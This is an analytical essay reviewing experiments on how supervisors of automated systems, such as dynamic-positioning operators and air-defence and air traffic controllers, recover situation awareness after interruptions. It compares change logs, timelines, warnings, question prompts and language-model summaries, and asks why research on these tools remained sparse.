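The 62 participants in the ship-defence experiment had more to do. They judged whether each aircraft was hostile, rated how soon the hostile ones would arrive and fired missiles at them, but could have only one missile in the air at a time. Each four-minute scenario included 27 aircraft, eight of which would hit the ship unless stopped.

In a study by Hodgetts and colleagues, 21 participants had no recovery tool. Another 21 had a timeline that showed each aircraft as a bar moving towards a red line, which it would cross at the moment of impact. The remaining 20 had a simplified version of the CHEX table. In half of the 16 scenarios, the screen went blank for 24 seconds while participants answered three yes-or-no questions about the mission.

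| | No tool | Timeline | Table of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action after the interruption | 2.1 seconds | 3.0 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Shifts of gaze between screen areas in the first 3 seconds | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Time spent looking at the tool in the first 40 seconds | – | 1.7 seconds | 1.0 seconds |

Participants without a tool were back to their earlier decision speed 20 to 40 seconds after the interruption. Those with a tool still seemed slightly slower at that point, although the difference was marginal (p = .08).

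The researchers scored defence by how many seconds each hostile aircraft was from impact when a missile destroyed it. Participants with the timeline did worse than those with no tool. Those with the table also tended to do worse, but not reliably. The timeline lowered scores about as much in uninterrupted scenarios as in interrupted ones, so it seems to have made the whole job harder, not just the recovery. Participants with the table also reported more mental load and time pressure than those without a tool.

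Oddly, the tool slowed people down even though they hardly looked at it. Hodgetts and colleagues suggest that deciding whether to look at it takes effort, and that overloaded participants narrowed their attention to one part of the screen. The eye movements partly fit this explanation. Without a tool, 117 of 165 first looks after an interruption went to the edge of the radar, compared with 3 of 165 with the timeline and none of 149 with the table. Participants with a tool mostly looked at the centre.

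However, the edge was of little use for the task, and the researchers can only speculate that people looked there to see the radar and the neighbouring readings together. Gaze also switched so completely from edge to centre that a difference in screen layout between the conditions might explain it. The findings of a slower first action and a weaker defence don't depend on how the eye movements are interpreted.

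Hodgetts and colleagues deliberately had no aircraft turn hostile during the interruption or in the 20 seconds before or after it, so that they could study the break in concentration separately from the harm of missing something critical. This is the most important limitation, because a list of missed changes had no newly hostile aircraft to show. The experiment could therefore show a tool's drawbacks much better than its benefits.

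### Why the experiments disagree

This difference in what happened during the interruption could by itself explain why one aid helped and the others did not. In the DP experiment, the readings began to change in the middle of the scenario, and the right response depended on those changes. For a rough idea of how much this matters, suppose a tool saves 2.5 seconds when something important has changed and costs 0.4 seconds when nothing has. If *p* is the share of returns after which something important has changed, the tool saves time overall when

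$$2.5p > 0.4(1 - p)$$

which holds if *p* is above about 14 per cent, or one return in seven. The two times come from different tasks, so the threshold is only an illustration, but it shows how the same tool could be worth having on one ship and a nuisance on another. It also leaves out errors, which may matter more than seconds.

The number of concurrent tasks may explain why the tools did harm, which the lack of important changes can't. When the alarm sounded on the simulated DP console, participants had one decision to make, and the arrows pointed to some of the facts they needed. In ship defence, using the tool took attention away from judging aircraft and firing missiles. Hodgetts and colleagues note that both tools had improved situation awareness in an earlier experiment with the same simulation, so people could evidently learn something from them, but that improvement may not have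 been worth the attention it took. Sasangohar's convoy commanders also had several things to do, yet they recovered much faster with a timeline, so competing tasks don't always cancel the benefit.

Clutter may have added to the problem. The arrows sat next to the readings they described, while the timeline and the table were in a separate panel to the right of the radar. The table also mixed trivial changes with critical ones. Hodgetts and colleagues propose putting the most important changes at the top of the table and showing critical information on the radar itself. A tool can still work well in a separate panel, though. The original CHEX table was also beside the map, and it did very well in 2005. Small aids can cause problems too, since uninterrupted participants complained even about the arrows.

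Practice is harder to rule out. The DP participants trained on up to ten scenarios with feedback, and the researchers excluded one person who could not get four out of five right. The ship-defence participants read a tutorial, answered questions about nine screenshots and did two training sessions. Hodgetts and colleagues found that people with a tool did not improve more over four successive scenarios than people without one. But the experiment lasted two hours, and an earlier study they cite found that people used the timeline better only with more experience. An operator who uses a display every day for a year could respond quite differently.

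The choice of measure also affects which tool looks good. A slower first action can be a sign of thoroughness, as it was for Ben, but thoroughness doesn't explain the delay of 0.4 to 0.8 seconds here. Participants looked at the tools for only about a tenth of a second on average in the first 3 seconds, and their defence was no better afterwards. The choice of measure matters more for the DP result, because the arrows would have looked nearly useless if van der Kleij and colleagues had recorded only response times.

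The most plausible explanation is that the tools in ship defence had little chance to help because nothing critical changed during the interruptions, and that they did harm because participants were already busy. An experiment could test this by having aircraft turn hostile during half of the interruptions in the same simulation. If the table still slowed participants and worsened their defence in those scenarios, the main problem would be the attention it takes.

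### Aids that appear only when needed

The arrows helped after interruptions and annoyed people at other times, so van der Kleij and colleagues suggest testing an adaptive aid, which appears only when the supervisor needs it. Their own accuracy figures give an idea of what it could achieve. If half of all alarms come after an interruption, the averages would be:

| When the arrows appear | Correct after an interruption | Correct without one | Average |
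|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 58% | 80% | 69% |
| Always | 78% | 70% | 74% |
| Only after interruptions | 78% | 80% | 79% |
| When a trigger that is right 70 per cent of the time switches them on | 72% | 77% | 74.5% |

An adaptive aid would beat one that is always on by 5 percentage points if its trigger were perfect, but by almost nothing if the trigger were wrong 30 per cent of the time. Even the 5-point advantage may not be real, because it depends on the drop from 80 to 70 per cent among uninterrupted participants, which was not statistically reliable.

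The researchers propose triggering the aid when the supervisor makes the eye movements that Gartenberg and colleagues identified as signs of recovery. But the aid would then appear only after the supervisor had begun to recover without it. The signs also seem to change under high workload, when help may be most welcome. The predictions that Smith and colleagues made from brain and eye signals are not yet accurate enough to trigger the aid.

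For interruptions, a cruder trigger that doesn't require inferring the operator's state of mind would probably work better. A console could switch the arrows on when the operator hangs up the telephone, returns to the chair or presses a button. Such a trigger would miss an operator who sits at the console but no longer follows what is happening.

A drop in performance can also trigger help. In *Adaptive automation for human supervision of multiple uninhabited vehicles* (2009), Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser had people supervise simulated drones and ground vehicles while watching for changes on a map. If someone noticed too few changes, software took over identifying targets. Participants noticed more changes and reported less workload than when the software identified targets all the time. The software relieved people of other work but did not show them what they had missed, so the study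 is better evidence for adapting help to need than for any particular recovery display.

Hodgetts and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite timing for their tools. They suggest removing the timeline or the table just after an interruption, when workload is highest, and bringing it back gradually as the person recovers. Each proposal is inferred from an experiment that did not test it. The better timing may depend on what the supervisor returns to. Someone returning to a single alarm needs to know at once what has changed, and bringing a tool back gradually would help little if that person were a DP operator with 17 seconds to act. Someone returning to ten aircraft may first need to deal with the nearest one.

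### A warning before the interruption

Warning supervisors of an interruption avoids the problem of a crowded screen, because the help comes before they leave. In *Effects of a Warning on Interruption Recovery in Dynamic Settings* (Labonté, Tremblay and Vachon, 2016), participants in a simulated ship-defence task sometimes received eight seconds' notice of an interruption. After interruptions with notice, they made faster and more accurate decisions than after those without it.

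In *Forewarning interruptions in dynamic settings* (2019), the same three researchers looked more closely at how the warning works. They compared scenarios with no interruption, an unexpected interruption, or an interruption announced by a sound, and recorded participants' decisions, eye movements and pupil size. After hearing the warning, participants put considerable mental effort into preparing. When they returned to the task, they took in information and made decisions faster, and their mental load was lower. The warning therefore moves some of the work of recovery to the seconds before the interruption.

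This result was far from certain in advance, because a warning lets people memorize the scene, but in a dynamic task the scene will be different when they return. In *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption*, Hodgetts and Jones found that time to prepare helped people resume a static puzzle, but that changing the visual cues during the interruption made it harder for them to recall what they had been doing. Many cues on a radar display change by themselves. *Solutions for effective task resumption*, a research summary from Québec's chief scientist, nevertheless attributes the benefit to participants having memorized the screen.

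Labonté and Vachon's experiment with slow-moving dots suggests that an outdated picture of the situation stays useful while little has moved. By the same reasoning, a warning should help less when the interruption is long or the situation changes abruptly.

A warning also requires someone or something to delay the interruption. A radio operator can wait eight seconds before putting through a routine call, and software can delay a message, but a fire alarm or an engineer's report of smoke should not be delayed. The warning also takes eight seconds away from the supervisor's main task, which may be busy at the time. Warnings only partly make up for interruptions, and people who receive them tend to overestimate how much they help.

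These limits matter less for a warning than they would for a display, because a warning is easy to add and takes up no screen space. It could also be combined with a change log, which would show supervisors what they could not have seen, while preparing for the interruption preserves what they already know.

### Questions that keep controllers engaged

Neither a warning nor an aid triggered by a telephone helps a supervisor who loses track during a long, quiet watch. In *Situation Awareness Prompts*, Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022) of Delft University of Technology tried to prevent this lapse by asking supervisors questions while the automation was working. Questions meant to measure awareness can also restore it, which is a defect in a measure, but the researchers used this effect deliberately.

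Their eight participants, four staff members and four students, supervised a fully automated air traffic control system in a simplified simulation. Every 100 seconds, a window beside the radar screen showed a yes-or-no question, which stayed open for up to 30 seconds while a bar counted down. The window also kept a running score of right and wrong answers. At some point the automation failed. An alarm sounded, the questions stopped, and the participant had to direct the aircraft by hand.

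Each participant was asked both easy and hard questions. The easy ones concerned perception and comprehension, such as whether a certain aircraft was a heavy type. The hard ones concerned comprehension and projection, such as whether a conflict between two aircraft would become critical in about a given number of minutes. The automation failed after either 7 or 29 minutes of supervision.

Workload jumped when the automation failed, but participants reported a smaller peak after hard questions than after easy ones (p = .035 about a minute after the failure). The effect seemed clearest after the long period of supervision, when one would expect people to be most out of the loop. Participants kept the aircraft more than the required 5 nautical miles apart in every run. Question difficulty had no reliable effect on how close the aircraft came to each other, how long collision alerts lasted or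 how many commands participants gave.

The experiment had no condition without questions, so it can't show that questions are better than leaving supervisors alone. It only compared hard questions with easy ones, and with eight people even that comparison is uncertain. Participants also found some of the hard questions unclear and guessed the answers, so the number of right answers is a poor measure of how much they knew.

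The tool has the same drawback as the arrows during uninterrupted monitoring, probably to a greater degree. A question can occupy the supervisor for up to 30 of every 100 seconds, and participants found the tool distracting. Those who had first experienced an early failure rated it as both more useful and more annoying. Kim and colleagues conclude that it may not suit working controllers and propose using it for training, where the questions would direct trainees' attention while the automation demonstrates the job. They also point out that answering questions gives no practice in controlling traffic by hand, which might be why performance did not improve. Bainbridge's concern about fading manual skills applies to any aid that only provides information.

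### Summaries written by language models

Arrows and tables show individual changes, but the supervisor has to work out how they are connected. A language model, an AI program that generates text, could turn a log into a few sentences. For Anna, it might write that the stern thruster stopped for 15 seconds during a gust, restarted and is now running close to its limit as the wind continues to rise. The model would then be doing some of the work of understanding the changes as well as finding them.

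A summary also saves reading time. In the earlier example, Anna had 17 seconds and could read eight of the twelve entries in her log. If the crucial entry is equally likely to be anywhere in an unsorted list, she would miss it a third of the time. She can read a 40-word summary in about 10 seconds. Even if the summary left out the crucial event one time in ten, she would learn of it more often than from the log. The software would need to prepare the summary during the call, because waiting 10 seconds for it to appear would use up most of her 17 seconds.

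Errors in a summary are harder to handle than the gaps left by reading the log slowly. Anna knows which log entries she hasn't read, but she can't tell what a summary has left out. The summary may also contain false statements. Apple used a language model to condense missed notifications on its phones, and in December 2024 the BBC complained that one summary of its news alerts included a false claim that a murder suspect had shot himself. Apple suspended the summaries for news apps the following month.

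Telling a model to be accurate doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 machine-written summaries of scientific texts with the originals. Summaries from most of the ten models had broader conclusions than the originals, even when the models were told to be accurate. Newer models may do better, and a log of thruster readings differs from a scientific paper, so the error rate for a ship would have to come from tests on ships' logs.

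The consequences also depend on whether the summary invents a fault or misses one. Anna loses a few seconds looking at the thruster panel if the summary reports a fault that never happened, but she may not look at all if it wrongly reports that everything is normal. Linking each sentence to the log entries behind it would let her check a surprising statement with one click, but it would not help with events the summary omits. Simple rules could guard against the worst omissions by always displaying certain events, such as a stopped thruster, whatever the model writes.

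A fair test would include some summaries with known errors and compare participants' decisions with those of people who have only the log. Measuring only decision time could make a bad summary look good, because someone who believes a false "all normal" can decide quickly.

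## Whether research lagged behind use, and why

Van der Kleij and colleagues justified their experiment by arguing that semi-autonomous systems were spreading (part of premise 1) while few researchers were developing tools to help supervisors recover awareness (premise 5). They gave no figures or sources for either claim.

### How many systems there are

The claim that the number of DP vessels had grown is plausible, but more vessels does not necessarily mean more operators on watch, because owners laid up hundreds of offshore vessels in the few years after oil prices collapsed in late 2014.

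IMCA's yearly totals count incident reports, not ships, so they can't show how much the DP fleet has grown. IMCA received 177 reports from 133 vessels for 2023 (IMCA, 2024) and a record 217 reports for 2024 (IMCA, *News in Brief from the DP Committee*). The fleet can hardly have grown by 23 per cent in a year, so most of the rise probably has another cause, such as companies reporting more often. The Nautical Institute, which certifies DP operators, has information on the ships themselves and supplied some of it for BIMCO's *Seafarer Workforce Report 2026* (2026). DP has also spread beyond oil and gas, for example to warships that clear mines and cruise ships in environmentally sensitive areas (Nautical Institute, *DP Brochure*, 2024).

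Growth is much easier to document on the roads. Waymo's software recalls covered 444 driverless taxis in February 2024, 1,212 in May 2025 and 3,067 in December 2025, according to its reports to the U.S. road safety regulator. These cars still rely on remote assistants. Far more people supervise a car from the driver's seat. In October 2025 the same regulator opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas with software that steers and brakes but requires the driver to keep watching, though not all of their owners use it.

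Premise 1, that use has grown, therefore holds for road vehicles and probably for ships, where it is poorly documented. But growth alone doesn't show that research has fallen behind. In *Supervisory Control Systems*, a 1983 report on research needs, Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues already pointed to the spread of automation and noted that the U.S. Army alone had 70 automated or computer-aided systems at the concept stage. Wang and colleagues made a similar remark about civilian systems in 2026, and it would have been true in any of the decades between.

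Research also doesn't have to grow as fast as use, because one good experiment on how to display thruster changes is as useful to a thousand ships as to a hundred. A better test for a lag is whether designers who wanted to help a returning supervisor could find displays tested under realistic conditions.

### What each team had read

In their 2006 draft, St. John and Smallman called the recovery of situation awareness an "under-explored area". Their evidence on recovery displays came mainly from their own experiments with CHEX.

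A month or so later, Scott and colleagues said at a conference that earlier tools for helping supervisors resume their work had had limited success. The only test they cited of such tools in a changing situation was the 2005 experiment by St. John and colleagues. Replay failed in that experiment but the change log did very well, so "limited success" fairly describes only replay. Scott's paper and the one from a month or so earlier appeared too close together for either team to have easily cited the other.

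Sasangohar and colleagues made a narrower claim in their 2013 review. They accepted that researchers had studied recovery tools for individual operators, but found "minimal research attention" to people who supervise a team, such as the commander of several drone operators. Besides CHEX and replay, they described two timelines and a tool that answered spoken questions about military logistics. They also found that most research on interruptions was about their effects, rather than ways to prevent, control or recover from them.

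Their review is a useful list, but not independent evidence of neglect. Scott had worked on both timelines, and Sasangohar had tested one of them for his thesis. The review is only five pages long, doesn't explain how they searched the literature, and omits St. John and Smallman's 2008 article. Authors also commonly justify a paper by saying that others have neglected its subject, and all these authors had tools or research of their own to present.

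Van der Kleij and colleagues cited that 2008 article and work by Gartenberg and colleagues. But they did not cite the 2013 review or any of the experiments with timelines, including the ship-defence experiment by Hodgetts and colleagues, so they understated how much research existed.

*Supporting dynamic change detection* (Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2016) is a particularly important omission. It found that CHEX helped people detect changes only when that was their whole task, and made them worse at it when it was one part of defending a ship. Participants in the DP experiment also had a single task, so this result would have been a reason for caution about using the arrows on a busy bridge. The journal received van der Kleij and colleagues' manuscript only three weeks after the 2016 paper appeared, but they revised it nine months later.

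Since 2018, researchers have mostly worked on related problems. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of interruptions but did not test a tool, and Kim and colleagues tried to keep controllers engaged before a failure. Smith and colleagues came closer to the adaptive support that van der Kleij and colleagues had proposed, but did not test a display.

### Few studies or many

Premise 5 can fairly be read as a claim about tools for recovery. Van der Kleij and colleagues can't have meant that research on supervisors was scarce in general, because they mention a long history of research showing that people are poor backups for automation.

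Read this way, the premise is true. By 2018, seven of the experiments discussed earlier had tested a replay, a log, a timeline or arrows on people returning to a changing situation, with 178 participants in total. Including the 2003 test of CHEX and the one by Vallières and colleagues would raise that number, but it would still be small compared with research on drivers, where Zhang and colleagues' analysis of takeover times alone covered more than 4,500 participants.

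Some of the wider literature is useful to designers of recovery tools, including research on displays that make an automated system's reasoning or plans visible. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reviews about 17 studies of these displays. In six of them, participants responded to the automation's proposals, for example by choosing between plans for a group of unmanned vehicles. A display that explains a plan might also help someone who has just returned from an interruption, but catching up on missed events is a different task from judging a proposal as it arrives.

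According to another review, *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*, researchers trying to improve operators' awareness have explored automation far more than other kinds of adaptive system. As an example that did not rely on automation, the review cites the 2006 experiment by Scott and colleagues, which had nine participants. This suggests that there were few such studies to choose from.

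There are few studies, and their findings disagree. Researchers have tested most of the designs no more than once, and not with the people who would use them. Testing an existing display with experienced operators who have several tasks to do would be more useful than another experiment showing that students benefit from a new one.

### Explanations for the gap

There is good evidence that researchers preferred static tasks. St. John and Smallman noted that earlier researchers often assumed nothing would change during the interruption, and Sasangohar and colleagues noted the same. Their reasons are a matter of conjecture, but convenience is a likely one. If the task pauses, everyone returns to exactly what they left. In a ship-defence game that keeps running, someone who shot down an aircraft before the interruption returns to a different situation from someone who didn't, and the researcher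 has to decide which changes matter.

The missing citations show that the research teams did not always know of one another's work. Differences in vocabulary may have contributed. Authors might discuss the same problem under "interruption recovery", "change detection", "out of the loop" or "takeover", and a search for one term can miss papers that use another. *Situation Awareness Recovery* called its subject "a novel concept", although St. John and Smallman had used the same phrase in the subtitle of their 2006 draft. That draft was unpublished, so it would have been easy to miss.

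Van der Kleij and colleagues recruited students because few experienced DP operators were available. Tijdeman's master's thesis, *Effects of change detection automation and interruption on monitor accuracy, situation awareness* (2016), had addressed the same question, and Van der Kleij and colleagues thank him for his help, so the two works may come from one project. The shortage of operators explains why the experiments provide little evidence about working operators, but not why there were so few experiments, since students were available for 35 euros each.

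The U.S. Office of Naval Research sponsored St. John and Smallman, who worked for a private company in San Diego. Canada's research council for science and engineering funded the 2013 review, and the Dutch research organisation TNO funded the DP experiment, which its own staff carried out. Scott and colleagues do not name a funder. Most of the tools were for warships, drones and convoys. Military priorities may have drawn attention away from civilian supervisors, but this is conjecture, and without military interest there might have been even less research. The papers do show that a few small groups produced most of the work, so the field could shrink noticeably when one of them moved on.

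St. John and Smallman blamed designers for overestimating how well people notice changes on a realistic display. Their evidence came mainly from experiment participants rather than designers, and the evidence on participants is mixed. In *Metacognitive monitoring and control in visual change detection* (McAnally, Morris and Best, 2017), novices estimated how likely they were to have detected a change correctly, and their estimates matched their performance reasonably well. But they were judging responses they had just made. It is harder to predict how well someone else will notice changes after an interruption such as a telephone call, so designers may still be overconfident.

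There is better evidence that supervisors depend on alarms. *Proactive Supervisory Decision Support from Trend-Based Monitoring*, which Smallman later co-wrote, found that supervisors in different domains followed essentially the same routine. They responded to alarms and alerts, so they dealt with problems only after they appeared. Whether this reliance discouraged anyone from developing recovery tools is again conjecture.

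An alarm may achieve little if someone cancels it without assessing it, as happened in an incident described in IMCA's *DP Event Bulletin 01/22* (2022). Two vessels were moving together in steps of 25 metres when one failed to stop at its set point and its thrusters began to speed up. The operator took forward and backward motion out of automatic control and stopped the vessel 7 metres past the set point. The crews discussed the overshoot and carried on, and a similar one happened on the next move.

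Finally, people may have expected full autonomy to make the supervisor unnecessary. None of these papers shows a funder or designer rejecting a recovery tool for this reason. Kim and colleagues report that some people foresee complete automation of air traffic control, but even then a person would step in when the automation fails. That supervisor would have less practice and more to catch up on, so the prospect of such automation should have increased interest in recovery.

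### Whether tools are the best answer

A shortage of research on recovery tools doesn't show that supervisors need them, because another safety measure might protect a ship or a car better or more cheaply.

With more staff, a second operator can watch the console during a telephone call, so nobody has to regain situation awareness afterwards. This works with any display, and the second person can also question a bad decision. But it is expensive, because with 12-hour watches and equal time at sea and on leave, filling one extra seat around the clock takes four people per ship. These people may also be hard to find. IMCA's *Offshore Support Vessels Global Supply* (2022) quoted a forecast that the world's merchant fleet would need 89,510 more officers by 2026. On a long, quiet watch, two operators may also each assume that the other is paying attention.

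Sasangohar and colleagues describe an experiment in which Daniel McFarlane compared four ways of interrupting people during a simulated emergency task: immediately, at fixed intervals, through an intermediary, or after a warning that let the person choose when to respond. Letting people choose gave the best overall performance, but they dealt with the new matter slightly sooner when interrupted immediately. Schrank and colleagues suggest limiting interruptions by having a remote assistant handle one vehicle's request at a time and do nothing else until it is resolved.

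Such rules cost little and need no new display, so they are a sensible first step. They work less well for team supervisors, who are often interrupted by unexpected conversations that software can't screen, some of which contain information the supervisor needs immediately. Supervisors whose work never pauses also have no obvious good moment for a call. Limiting calls doesn't help an operator whose attention drifts during a quiet watch.

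*Slower failure.* In the earlier example, Anna's ship was 36 metres from a platform when a fault drove it forward, and she had 30 seconds to reverse the thrusters. Suppose the control system had limited forward thrust near the platform to half as much, but still allowed full reverse thrust. The ship would gain speed at 0.02 metres per second every second and slow down at 0.04. After *t* seconds it would have covered 0.01*t*² metres and would need another 0.005*t*² metres to stop, so

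$$0.015t^2 = 36$$

which gives 49 seconds. Anna needed 39.4 seconds without any aid, so she would now be in time. The limit gains her 19 seconds, whereas the arrows saved participants an average of 2.5. It would have a price, since a ship with less forward thrust is also less able to resist a gust from ahead.

Spare equipment can prevent the emergency. IMCA's *DP Event Bulletin 04/23* (2023) describes a vessel working beside an oil platform when one of the two generators on a switchboard failed. The other took over its load, and the vessel held its position. After such a failure, a ship has less in reserve for the next fault, but its position looks as steady as before. An operator returning from a call would still need to find out that the generator had failed, but would have more time to do it.

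An automatic stop is probably the best solution wherever stopping is safe, because slow recovery then mainly causes delay, as with remotely assisted cars. It doesn't suit an aircraft in flight, or a ship beside a platform, because the ship will drift if its thrusters stop. The case for recovery tools is therefore stronger for ships and aircraft than for cars.

Automation could also keep supervisors involved by handing back some of the work when their attention falls. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a system, tested on 14 professionals, that estimates a controller's vigilance from brain activity and eye movements and adjusts the level of automation to match. If it works, it prevents the loss of awareness that other measures only repair. But according to *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control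 as an aviation safety risk*, systems that act on such measurements remain largely absent from air traffic control. Designers would have to know which response helps and how far vigilance should fall before it starts, so that it doesn't disrupt normal work.

Training is a simpler way to prepare people, and it would have helped the supply-vessel operator who misjudged what his ship could still do after a thruster failure. People interviewed about medical AI for *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* also wanted training and the authority to override the software. One of them distinguished knowing how to use a device from knowing how to supervise a system.

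Practice matters whichever of these measures an operator relies on, but people may stop practising when automation is good. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people practise less as an automated checker improves. With the weakest of three checkers, people keep practising, and detection falls from 86.8 to 75.0 per cent when the checker fails. With the best, they stop practising, and detection falls from 99.3 to 21.5 per cent. Detection then takes time to recover as people start practising again.

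These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of real people. In the figures for the moment of failure, the best checker gives a higher average than the weakest unless it is out of action more than about 19 per cent of the time. A change log would surely be more reliable than that. On a ship, though, the average matters less than whether the log is likely to fail in the same power cut that stops the thrusters.
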